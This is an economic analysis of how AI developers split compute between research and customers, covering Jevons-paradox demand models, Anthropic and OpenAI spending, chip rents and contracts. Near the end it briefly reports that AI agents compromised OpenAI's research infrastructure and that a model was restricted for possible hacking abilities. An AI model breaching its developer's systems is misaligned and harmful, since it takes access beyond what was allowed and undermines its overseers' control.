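Many of the eventual uses may not exist yet. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a lower price can bring in work that wasn't worth doing with AI before. According to a later version of Demirer and colleagues' study, as quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy" in all but a few industries. A study of today's customers can't measure demand from products not yet built.

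The July discount offers slight evidence of this delay. When it ended, the prices of Terra and Luna roughly doubled but stayed below their launch levels. Even so, average daily use over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than during the discount. Some developers may have tested the models while they were cheap and then built them into products, but six days is too short to separate this from the ordinary growth of a new model.

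When customers respond slowly to lower prices, an efficiency gain can free compute for research that is later needed to serve those customers. Suppose the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 in the first year and 1.5 after several years. If efficiency rises fourfold and the full saving is passed on in lower prices, the compute used to serve customers would fall from 40 units to 20 and then rise to 80.

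If efficiency keeps improving, a delay in customers' response frees compute only once, not every year. Suppose efficiency triples each year, the price falls in proportion, elasticity is 1 and customers respond one year late. Serving compute falls from 40 units to about 13 in the first year. In the second year, customers triple their use in response to the first price cut, but a second efficiency gain cuts the compute per task to a third, so serving still takes about 13 units. The company keeps the roughly 27 units it freed in the first year but frees no more.

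### Does rising token use prove Jevons right?

Axios' *AI's compute wars* makes the common argument that as AI gets cheaper, use grows faster than costs fall, so total spending rises, which is the "Classic Jevons Paradox". But use can also grow because models get better or more companies start using them. Testing for the paradox therefore requires comparing the compute customers use now with what they would have used without the efficiency gain, not just with last year's use.

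Suppose token use rises tenfold while compute per token and price both fall to a quarter of their original levels. Serving compute then rises to 2.5 times its original level. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the lower price doubled token use and other causes raised it fivefold. Serving compute would have risen fivefold without the efficiency gain, so the gain halved it. If elasticity is 1.5, the lower price raised token use eightfold and other causes raised it by only a quarter. The gain then doubled serving compute, as Jevons would have expected. Total token use and serving compute are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from those totals which elasticity is right.

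Lower prices per token can't explain most of the recent growth in use on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, while use grew quickly. Lisk found that weekly use tripled in 27 weeks while the list prices of individual models barely changed.

Customers got better models for their money. During 2025, the median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index of benchmark results. Caoui (2025) estimates that more intelligent models accounted for 61 per cent of the rise in the average user's benefit from AI chat services between 2024 and 2025. This estimate measures benefit rather than use, but it suggests that customers care about quality as well as price.

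Part of this shift towards better models may itself be a rebound. If an efficiency gain makes a large model as cheap as a small one used to be, customers may move to the large model and use more compute per token. Their token count and the price they pay might not change. This rebound would therefore appear in a measure of total compute but not in one based on tokens.

New models don't seem to cause sudden jumps in total use. Demirer and colleagues looked at major launches on OpenRouter and found only one, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, that visibly lifted total use above its trend. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the new model rose almost exactly as fast as use of the previous version fell. This fits with AI spreading gradually to more companies and tasks, which better models and lower prices could both encourage. OpenRouter's figures also include customers who used to buy tokens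 elsewhere, so they probably overstate growth in the whole market.

### When customers are already waiting

All of these calculations assume that customers can buy as much as they want at the current price, but in spring 2026 many could not. Axios reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, and that the company had capped use during peak hours. Fast Company Middle East reported that Anthropic had also stopped customers from using their subscriptions to run OpenClaw, an AI agent tool, and that OpenAI had ended a temporary doubling of the limits on Codex, its coding tool. Ending a temporary offer is weaker evidence of a shortage than imposing a cap. OpenAI also promised higher limits when Anthropic imposed its cap, so OpenAI was probably less short of compute.

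Anthropic's own account suggests that its compute shortage continued. In an updated filing for its planned share sale, quoted in the Tribune (2026), the company said it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company selling shares has a reason to emphasise demand, but Anthropic's spending supports the claim. In the quarter ending in September, it bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, even though, by its account, this cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year agreements.

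Companies that rent out computing power are also short of it. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either.

If customers want more than a company can serve, it can sell some of the compute freed by an efficiency gain without cutting its price. Suppose the 40 units that serve customers meet only two thirds of demand at the current price. After a fourfold efficiency gain, the existing work takes 10 units and meeting the full demand takes 15. The company can sell 5 of the 30 freed units at the current price, but would have to lower its price to sell the other 25. If demand were four times what the company was serving, customers would use all 30 freed units at the current price, and revenue from the same chips would quadruple. In general, if customers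 want d times as much as they get, the compute used to serve them changes by a factor of d × g^(θε − 1), as long as the company has enough chips to meet the demand.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large d is. A usage limit shows that d is above one for some customers, but not by how much, and d can change with the time of day. Axios, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. Customer demand might therefore absorb freed chips in the afternoon but not at night, when the company could use them for research.

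A shortage also makes it harder to learn about demand from token counts. When a company can't serve everyone, it sells more tokens as soon as new chips arrive or software improves, whether or not the price changes. Growth in the use of Anthropic's models during 2026 may therefore reflect its supply of compute more than its customers' response to price. While customers and researchers are both waiting for the same chips, the company's managers decide how much of a saving goes to research.

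## How do AI companies divide computing power between research and customers?

A company gets the most from its chips when an extra hour of chip time is worth as much in research as customers would pay for it. In practice, companies divide their chips very differently. OpenAI probably gave customers a larger share of its computing power in 2025 than in 2024, while Anthropic gave them a smaller share in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Inference was becoming more efficient throughout, so efficiency alone can't explain why the two companies' shares changed in opposite directions.

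### What one more chip-hour is worth

Suppose a company can use a chip-hour to serve customers, who will pay $10 for it, or to run an experiment that should add $15 to future profits. It should run the experiment. As the company moves more chips to research, each additional experiment is worth less because it runs the most valuable ones first, and it starts turning away customers who would have paid more than $10. Once the two values meet, perhaps at $12, the company would lose by moving another chip. The value of an experiment is an expected value, since most experiments may add nothing while a few add a great deal. It also depends on timing, because profits in two years count for less than profits today.

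The rule compares the next chip-hour in each use, and averages can mislead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. Another dollar of serving could have brought in much less. If customers already buy all they want at the current price, the company has to cut the price to sell more, and its existing customers then pay less too. With one price for everyone and a price elasticity of demand ε, an extra unit of work changes revenue by

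price × (1 − 1/ε)

At an elasticity of 1.5, each extra unit sold raises the company's revenue by a third of the price. Demirer and colleagues measured an elasticity of 1.11 among hosts of the same open-weight model, and at that level the gain is a tenth of the price. Below 1, selling more lowers revenue, so the company should hold its price and use the spare chips for research.

Customers who are already waiting will pay the full price, so if efficiency rises fourfold, a chip-hour that used to earn $10 from serving them earns $40. The value of research probably rises by less, because ordinary training experiments gain little. A company with a long queue of customers may therefore respond by moving chips from research to serving customers. Once it has served the queue, the next chip-hour earns far less (about $4 if elasticity is 1.11), and research probably becomes the better use. In the 100-unit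 company, serving the queue took only 5 of the 30 freed units, so research could use the other 25.

Anthropic's choices suggest that its managers valued research highly. The company had more demand than it could serve, yet Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic took in roughly $5.50 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If the waiting customers were worth as much as the existing ones, its managers must have expected the last dollar they spent on research compute to be worth at least $5.50.

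The waiting customers may have been worth less than that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that many customers pay by the token, but individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. When a subscriber reaches a usage limit, providing more computing power earns the company nothing unless the subscriber stays or buys a more expensive plan because of it.

### Rivals, cash and chips the developer doesn't control

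Competition can make research worth more to one company than to the industry as a whole. For example, a company should fund a $100 project that would bring in only $60 from new customers if it would also stop a rival from taking $70 of existing business. Its rivals face the same calculation, so each may spend more on research than it would if the others held back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. On his reading, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

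Competition can also push developers to give customers more computing power, because customers who can't get enough from one developer may move to another and stay there. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that daily use of OpenAI's Codex had risen tenfold since early August 2026, while Anthropic was short of computing power. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has presented its larger supply to investors as an advantage.

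A company that needs cash may serve customers even when research would be worth more in the long run, because customers pay now and research may take years to earn anything. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. Those figures come from accounts that reached the press, not from a public filing. A company with such a gap needs investors to cover it, and growing revenue helps persuade them.

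Anthropic was under less immediate pressure. At the end of June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to its filing, as quoted by thezvi. It could afford to fund research for a long time before it paid for itself.

Managers may also value research for reasons other than profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. After the share sale, a company that the founders control will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors who wanted more revenue and less research would find it hard to force a change.

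Some of the chips that run a developer's models may not be available for its research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not control the chips that run its models there. If better software frees some of those chips, the cloud company may decide how to use them.

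The clearest example is Microsoft's use of OpenAI models, where an efficiency gain now gives OpenAI neither computing power nor money. Epoch AI's high estimate is that the chips Microsoft used for this purpose were equivalent to about 25 per cent of OpenAI's own fleet. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for this computing power and counted only 20 per cent of the revenue as its own. It has received no share of the revenue since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

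Anthropic pays for the computing power behind its sales through the three cloud companies and counts all the revenue as its own. Epoch AI estimates that these sales used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The share may have grown since, because Hindustan Times reports that these sales brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If they needed as much computing power per dollar of revenue as its other sales, they used up to 13 per cent of Anthropic's total. It is unclear how much of this is beyond the company's control, since it describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

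### What the record shows for OpenAI and two smaller developers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would bring research costs for 2024 to $2 billion and the total with training to $5 billion. Assuming three years would raise that total to $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last three months of the year were projections.

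Epoch AI finds that by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between research and inference (running models for users). Its reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, so an even split would mean about $8 billion for each. Research spending would then have risen by about $3 billion and inference spending by more than $6 billion. Inference would have received roughly two thirds of the increase, even though software improvements were reducing the compute needed for each task.

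Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch AI used their documents to separate research compute from inference.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
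| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |

A developer has to create a model before selling access to it, and creating it costs the same for a thousand customers as for a million, while the cost of inference grows with use. A young company will therefore tend to use most of its compute for research, and the research share can fall as customers arrive even if the company never cuts a research project. The four rows fit this explanation but are too few to establish a pattern.

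Most research compute doesn't go into final training runs. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. For example, a run with 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $400 million.

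Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released. To allow for the time between development and release, Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

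The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because one model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated final training cost and could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the cost of developing those models is still counted in the research total.

Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's high share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. For all three companies, a forecaster who tracked only the size of released models could miss a large rise in research compute.

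### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published much more detail in October 2026, when it filed the documents for its share sale. Tom's Hardware used them to compare the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but estimated the figures for free access and research itself.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $15.1 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $6.6 billion |
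| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | $4.7 billion |

Serving paying customers took at most 44 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. Adding the highest estimates for free access raises these shares to 49 and 34 per cent, which is still a large fall. The research total includes running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the company's own staff, so some of it pays for AI agents rather than for training and testing new models.

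About $1.4 billion of the $6.6 billion increase in compute spending went to serving paying customers. On these estimates, at least $4.7 billion, or about 70 per cent, went to training, research and internal use.

Most of that $4.7 billion came from growth in total spending. If research had kept the same share of a budget that grew almost fourfold, its spending would still have risen by about $3.4 billion. The remaining $1.3 billion came from Anthropic giving research a larger share of its budget. An efficiency gain might have helped to pay for either part.

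The filing replaces earlier estimates based on press reports. Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a total of $6.8 billion. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, found a total of $7.3 billion in the draft prospectus. Reports before the amended filing also put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the official figure as $16.96 billion.

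In that third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). This was more than in the whole first half of the year. The company attributed its operating loss mainly to the $5 billion of short-term capacity. Anthropic bought this capacity to meet customer demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Serving may therefore have regained some of its lost share, but the quarterly total alone isn't enough to confirm this.

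### Did the efficiency gain pay for the research?

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with it reinvesting an efficiency gain in research, but also with other explanations. If inference became three times as efficient between the two half-years, which is the central estimate for a year, Anthropic saved almost $4.8 billion on its work for paying customers in early 2026. That work cost $2.4 billion and would have cost about $7.1 billion without the gain. The saving is close to the $4.7 billion rise in research spending.

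The match is probably a coincidence. Efficiency could plausibly have grown by a factor of 1.5 to 6.8, which would put the saving between $1.2 billion and $13.8 billion. The upper end exceeds Anthropic's entire compute bill because the company could not have done the same work without such a large gain.

Even a precise figure for the saving wouldn't be enough to calculate the reinvestment share, because the share depends on what Anthropic would have done without the gain. It might have served the same customers at a cost of $7.1 billion, leaving less than $2 billion for research and free access, in which case nearly all of the saving went to research. Or it might have kept its research budget at $5.9 billion and turned most of those customers away. Research would then have received the same amount without the gain, and the reinvestment share would be zero. Anthropic was already limiting what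 customers could use, so the true share could lie well between these extremes.

The rise in revenue isn't a reliable measure of the efficiency gain either. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of serving cost rose about sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84, but part of that rise could have come without any saving in compute, if customers moved from fixed subscriptions to paying by the token or chose models with a higher profit margin. The shortage also held down serving costs. With more chips, Anthropic could have served more of the waiting customers, and serving would have taken a larger share of its spending without any change in efficiency.

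Price cuts may already be returning some of the savings to customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. In September, the company said that its model Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, while "preserving our margins". If the margin stayed the same percentage of each task's price, customers received the full saving.

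### How revenue turns into research compute

Revenue from customers can still support research later by buying new chips. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on all compute, including research, in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times reports that the company attributes the increase to better models, which made its technology faster and more efficient to develop and serve.

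Luck or a cautious forecast also helped Anthropic earn more from the same chips. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered much of its spring 2026 capacity between late 2024 and mid-2025, when its quarterly revenue was still below $1 billion. Demand then grew faster than the company had planned for.

Long contracts also delay the indirect route. If an efficiency gain raises revenue in spring 2026 and the company spends the money on its usual contracts, the new chips arrive between spring and autumn 2027. Direct reinvestment has no such delay, so a forecast with a single reinvestment share would leave out this difference in timing.

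A company can get chips sooner through short-term contracts, which are more expensive. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58 per cent in the third. Revenue per dollar of compute spending fell from $2.08 to about $1.71. If short-term capacity cost twice as much as long-term capacity, $1 billion of new revenue would buy half as much computing power. Research can benefit even if the company rents the short-term chips for customers, because it can then leave more of its long-term capacity with researchers.

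Outside finance lets a company order chips before it has earned the money to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows an infrastructure plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and lent another $15.2 billion to build data centres.

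The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The interest rate is 5.75 per cent on the largest part of this protected debt and 8.5 per cent on the debt without Broadcom's support. Some of the difference arises because the unprotected lenders are also repaid after the others. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute.

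Selling shares can raise even more. In its November filing, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, it would raise roughly $59 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending.

Lenders and shareholders fund AI companies based on the revenue they expect. An efficiency gain that makes investors more confident can therefore increase research compute before it increases revenue. This makes the effect of the gain harder to measure, because a company that can borrow easily might have ordered the same chips without it.

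Borrowing and long contracts may later lead AI companies to shift chips from research back to customers. Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure had reached about $895 billion by the time of its amended filing, and it must pay many of them even if it doesn't use the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic was earning at its second-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover this spending. If growth falls short, the company may need to earn money from chips it had intended for research.

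The supply of chips sets another limit. Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that greatly accelerating chip production would require dramatic economic changes. An individual developer can still expand by renting chips that someone else would have used. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, while Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million. Renting can be expensive. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs about $3.1 billion a month.

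One developer can expand this way more easily than all the leading developers can at once. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. By Li's estimate, the peak computing capacity of all AI chips grew only 2.6-fold over a full year. If developers spend their new revenue on the same limited supply, they will bid up the price of chips, and part of the money will go to chip makers and data-centre owners instead of buying more research.

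## Is saved capacity ever retired or left idle?

AI companies had little reason to leave saved computing power unused in 2026. Chips several years old still rented for far more than they probably cost to run, so an owner with no work for a chip could usually rent it to someone else.

A company can retire a model without retiring any chips, because it uses the same chips to run another model. An old chip still adds to the world's supply of computing power if it moves to lighter work, such as running smaller models, or if its owner rents it to another company. The supply falls only when the owner switches a chip off or has no work for it.

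Customers move to new models quickly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. Keeping an old model available ties up chips even when few people use it, because its weights fill the chips' memory and it gets too few requests to process in large batches. If an old model received 1 per cent of a company's requests but occupied 3 per cent of its chips, moving those users to a newer model that could serve them with 1 per cent of the chips would free 2 per cent.

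### When an old chip stops paying for itself

Switching off a chip doesn't recover what the owner paid for it, so the owner should keep it running as long as its output is worth more than its power and upkeep. Suppose an old chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1 kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 10 cents an hour. If upkeep costs another 20 cents an hour, the chip is worth running whenever it can earn more than 30 cents an hour.

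An efficiency gain can push a chip below that line if it makes chip time less valuable. Suppose every chip serves customers and efficiency rises by a factor of g. Each chip-hour now completes g times as many tasks, but to sell them all, companies have to cut the price per task by a factor of g^(1/ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The value of a chip-hour therefore changes by a factor of

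g × g^(−1/ε) = g^(1 − 1/ε)

With a threefold efficiency gain and an elasticity of 0.5, chip time loses two thirds of its value, so a chip that earned $1 an hour would earn 33 cents, barely enough to keep it running. At an elasticity of 1 the value doesn't change, and at 1.5 it rises by 44 per cent. The formula leaves out research, which would take up some of the chips as they became cheaper and so slow the fall in their value.

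Where power is the limit, an owner may replace chips that still make money. A hypothetical 10-megawatt site could run 10,000 old chips at 1 kilowatt each or 5,000 new ones at 2 kilowatts each. If each new chip does the work of six old ones, it does three times as much work per watt. In the table, one unit of work is an old chip's hourly output, priced at $1.

| Per hour | Keep the old chips | Replace them |
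|---|---|---|
| Work done | 10,000 units | 30,000 units |
| Income | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Power and upkeep | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Purchase of new chips, spread over their life | $0 | $9,000 |
| Left over | $7,000 | $18,000 |

The old chips earn more than three times their running costs, but the owner gains $11,000 an hour by replacing them with new ones. With another 10 megawatts, it would keep both sets. If the price of a unit of work fell to 40 cents, the old chips would still clear $1,000 an hour while the new ones would only break even, so the owner would keep the old ones. High demand for computing can therefore shorten a chip's life at a site that is short of electricity, although it also makes the chip easier to sell to someone with electricity to spare.

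OpenAI's growth in 2025 gives an idea of how much computing power per watt can improve. Its data-centre power roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to about 1.74 million. That is about 40 per cent more computing power per gigawatt at the end of the year than at the start.

### What old chips earned in 2026

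Rents for most older chips rose during the year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that the rent for an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, had risen 40 per cent. Figures from the data company Silicon Data, in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, show the hourly rate rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. By October even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which drew on an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. China had a similar shortage. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) found that the cheapest A100 machines in the Yangtze River Delta were no longer available, which raised the average rent there to about 6.8 yuan per chip-hour.

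The very oldest chips did worse. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices at 75 providers and groups chips into three sets by release date. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, while the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of chips and providers listed changes from month to month, which may explain part of either change. Even after falling 40 per cent, the median price for the oldest group is more than three times the running cost assumed above.

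Chips of that age can still do useful work. Nvidia's V100 is nearly ten years old, but *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that it can run some medium-sized language models and that buyers pay about $200 extra for the version with more memory.

Better software may have helped raise rents for old chips by letting them run models that were once too demanding for them. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) offers this as one explanation for the rise, along with the Jevons paradox, but has no data to separate the effect of better software from that of a general shortage. Because demand was also growing for other reasons, we can't tell from high rents how efficiency gains affect old chips.

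Chip rents are also relevant to a dispute over how companies account for chips. A company spreads the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, so a $30,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to costs over three years but only $5,000 over six. Some companies favour a longer life, while critics think about three years is right. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of stretching chip lifetimes to make their profits look better. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent higher than if they had fallen steadily to zero over six years. That supports the longer lifetimes for now, though rents can fall again.

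A chip's accounting lifetime doesn't determine how long it stays in use. A fully depreciated chip can run for years more, and an owner short of power may remove one that still has a book value of $10,000.

### Chips that have nothing to do

Many of the world's unused chips are probably new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installing a chip takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The other fifth to two fifths were waiting for buildings, power or cabling. This delay has little to do with efficiency gains and may be getting shorter. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks.

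Utilisation of installed chips can mean the share of hours in which a chip has work, or the share of its maximum arithmetic speed that it reaches while working. A chip that serves a single user can have high utilisation by the first measure and very low utilisation by the second. TensorFeed claims that SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre was running at roughly 11 per cent before Anthropic rented it. The claim is unconfirmed, and such a low figure could result from slow software as easily as from idle machines.

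### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, began renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX said in its share-sale documents, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus II. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, said his company would use Colossus for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The chips stayed in the world's supply and went from one developer to another's customers.

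SpaceX probably rented the chips out because the rent was attractive, rather than because it had no work for them. Cape Fear Advisors argues in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the company's existing capacity was not sitting idle, and notes that SpaceX warned investors it needed many more AI chips than it could get. An amended version of the documents, quoted in Robonomics's *SpaceX*, put the capacity for Anthropic at about 325,000 chips across both sites. At $1.25 billion a month, that works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour, including storage and networking. Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying well above the usual price.

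Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that renting out capacity has since become the main source of SpaceX's AI income, ahead of its own models. Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. SpaceX's finance chief, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, said that new capacity was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. The company expects to have 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and plans to add 10 more in 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. Hargreaves Lansdown doubts that it can find the land, power and chips for that in a year. A developer that builds data centres for tenants isn't disposing of a surplus, so its rentals are weak evidence of what it would do with capacity freed by better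 software.

### Paying whether or not the chips run

Contracts can remove a developer's reason to leave rented chips idle. Suppose a developer rents chips at $3 an hour and can cancel any hour it doesn't need. It will run an experiment only if it expects the result to be worth more than $3 per chip-hour. If it owes the $3 anyway, leaving the chip idle saves nothing, so even an experiment worth 50 cents per chip-hour is worth running.

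Much of Anthropic's capacity comes with such terms. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that about 80 per cent of the company's planned spending with six partners was either payable regardless of use or non-cancellable. The agreements with Google and Amazon set minimum spending levels. If Anthropic spends less, the company wrote, "we must pay Google the difference". Using less saves Anthropic money only while its spending is above the minimum, because below that level another hour of use costs nothing extra.

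Developers accept these terms partly because lenders want them. Epoch AI explains in its study of AI finance that a fixed payment over several years gives outside investors a reason to buy the chips and build the data centres. After an efficiency gain, a developer with such contracts normally can't hand back the chips it no longer needs until the contracts expire.

However, about $214 billion of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic had committed by early November was subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The SpaceX agreements are the easiest large ones to leave. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic had more chips than it could use, cancelling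 these agreements would save it up to $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX might also cancel, perhaps because another tenant offers more.

### What a fall in demand would do

If Anthropic lost customers to a rival, the rival would need more chips, and total chip use might barely change. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments, and could use the spare capacity for research as long as it could afford them. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) warns that if new capacity arrives on time but too few customers come to use it, the company will be paying for idle computers.

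A fall across the whole industry would be more serious because every developer would try to shed chips at once. Rents would drop, and the first chips owners switched off would be those that do the least work per unit of power. At the running cost of 30 cents assumed earlier, rents would have to fall by about 70 per cent before owners switched off the oldest group, and by about 90 per cent before they switched off H100s. Long before then, lower rents would attract researchers and smaller companies that can't afford the chips now.

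Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, suit a narrower group of users than Nvidia's, and an analyst quoted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* sees a higher risk that their owners could not lease them again. If Anthropic stopped paying, its lenders might recover thousands of working TPUs and have trouble finding other users for them.

### OpenAI's reallocation in August 2026

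OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how quickly researchers find other uses for chips. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

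On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

These percentages imply that, of every 100 chips before the restriction, Astra-class models had roughly 25 and the other models 75. Astra-class models then fell to about 10 and the others rose to 87. The total fell by only about 2 per cent.

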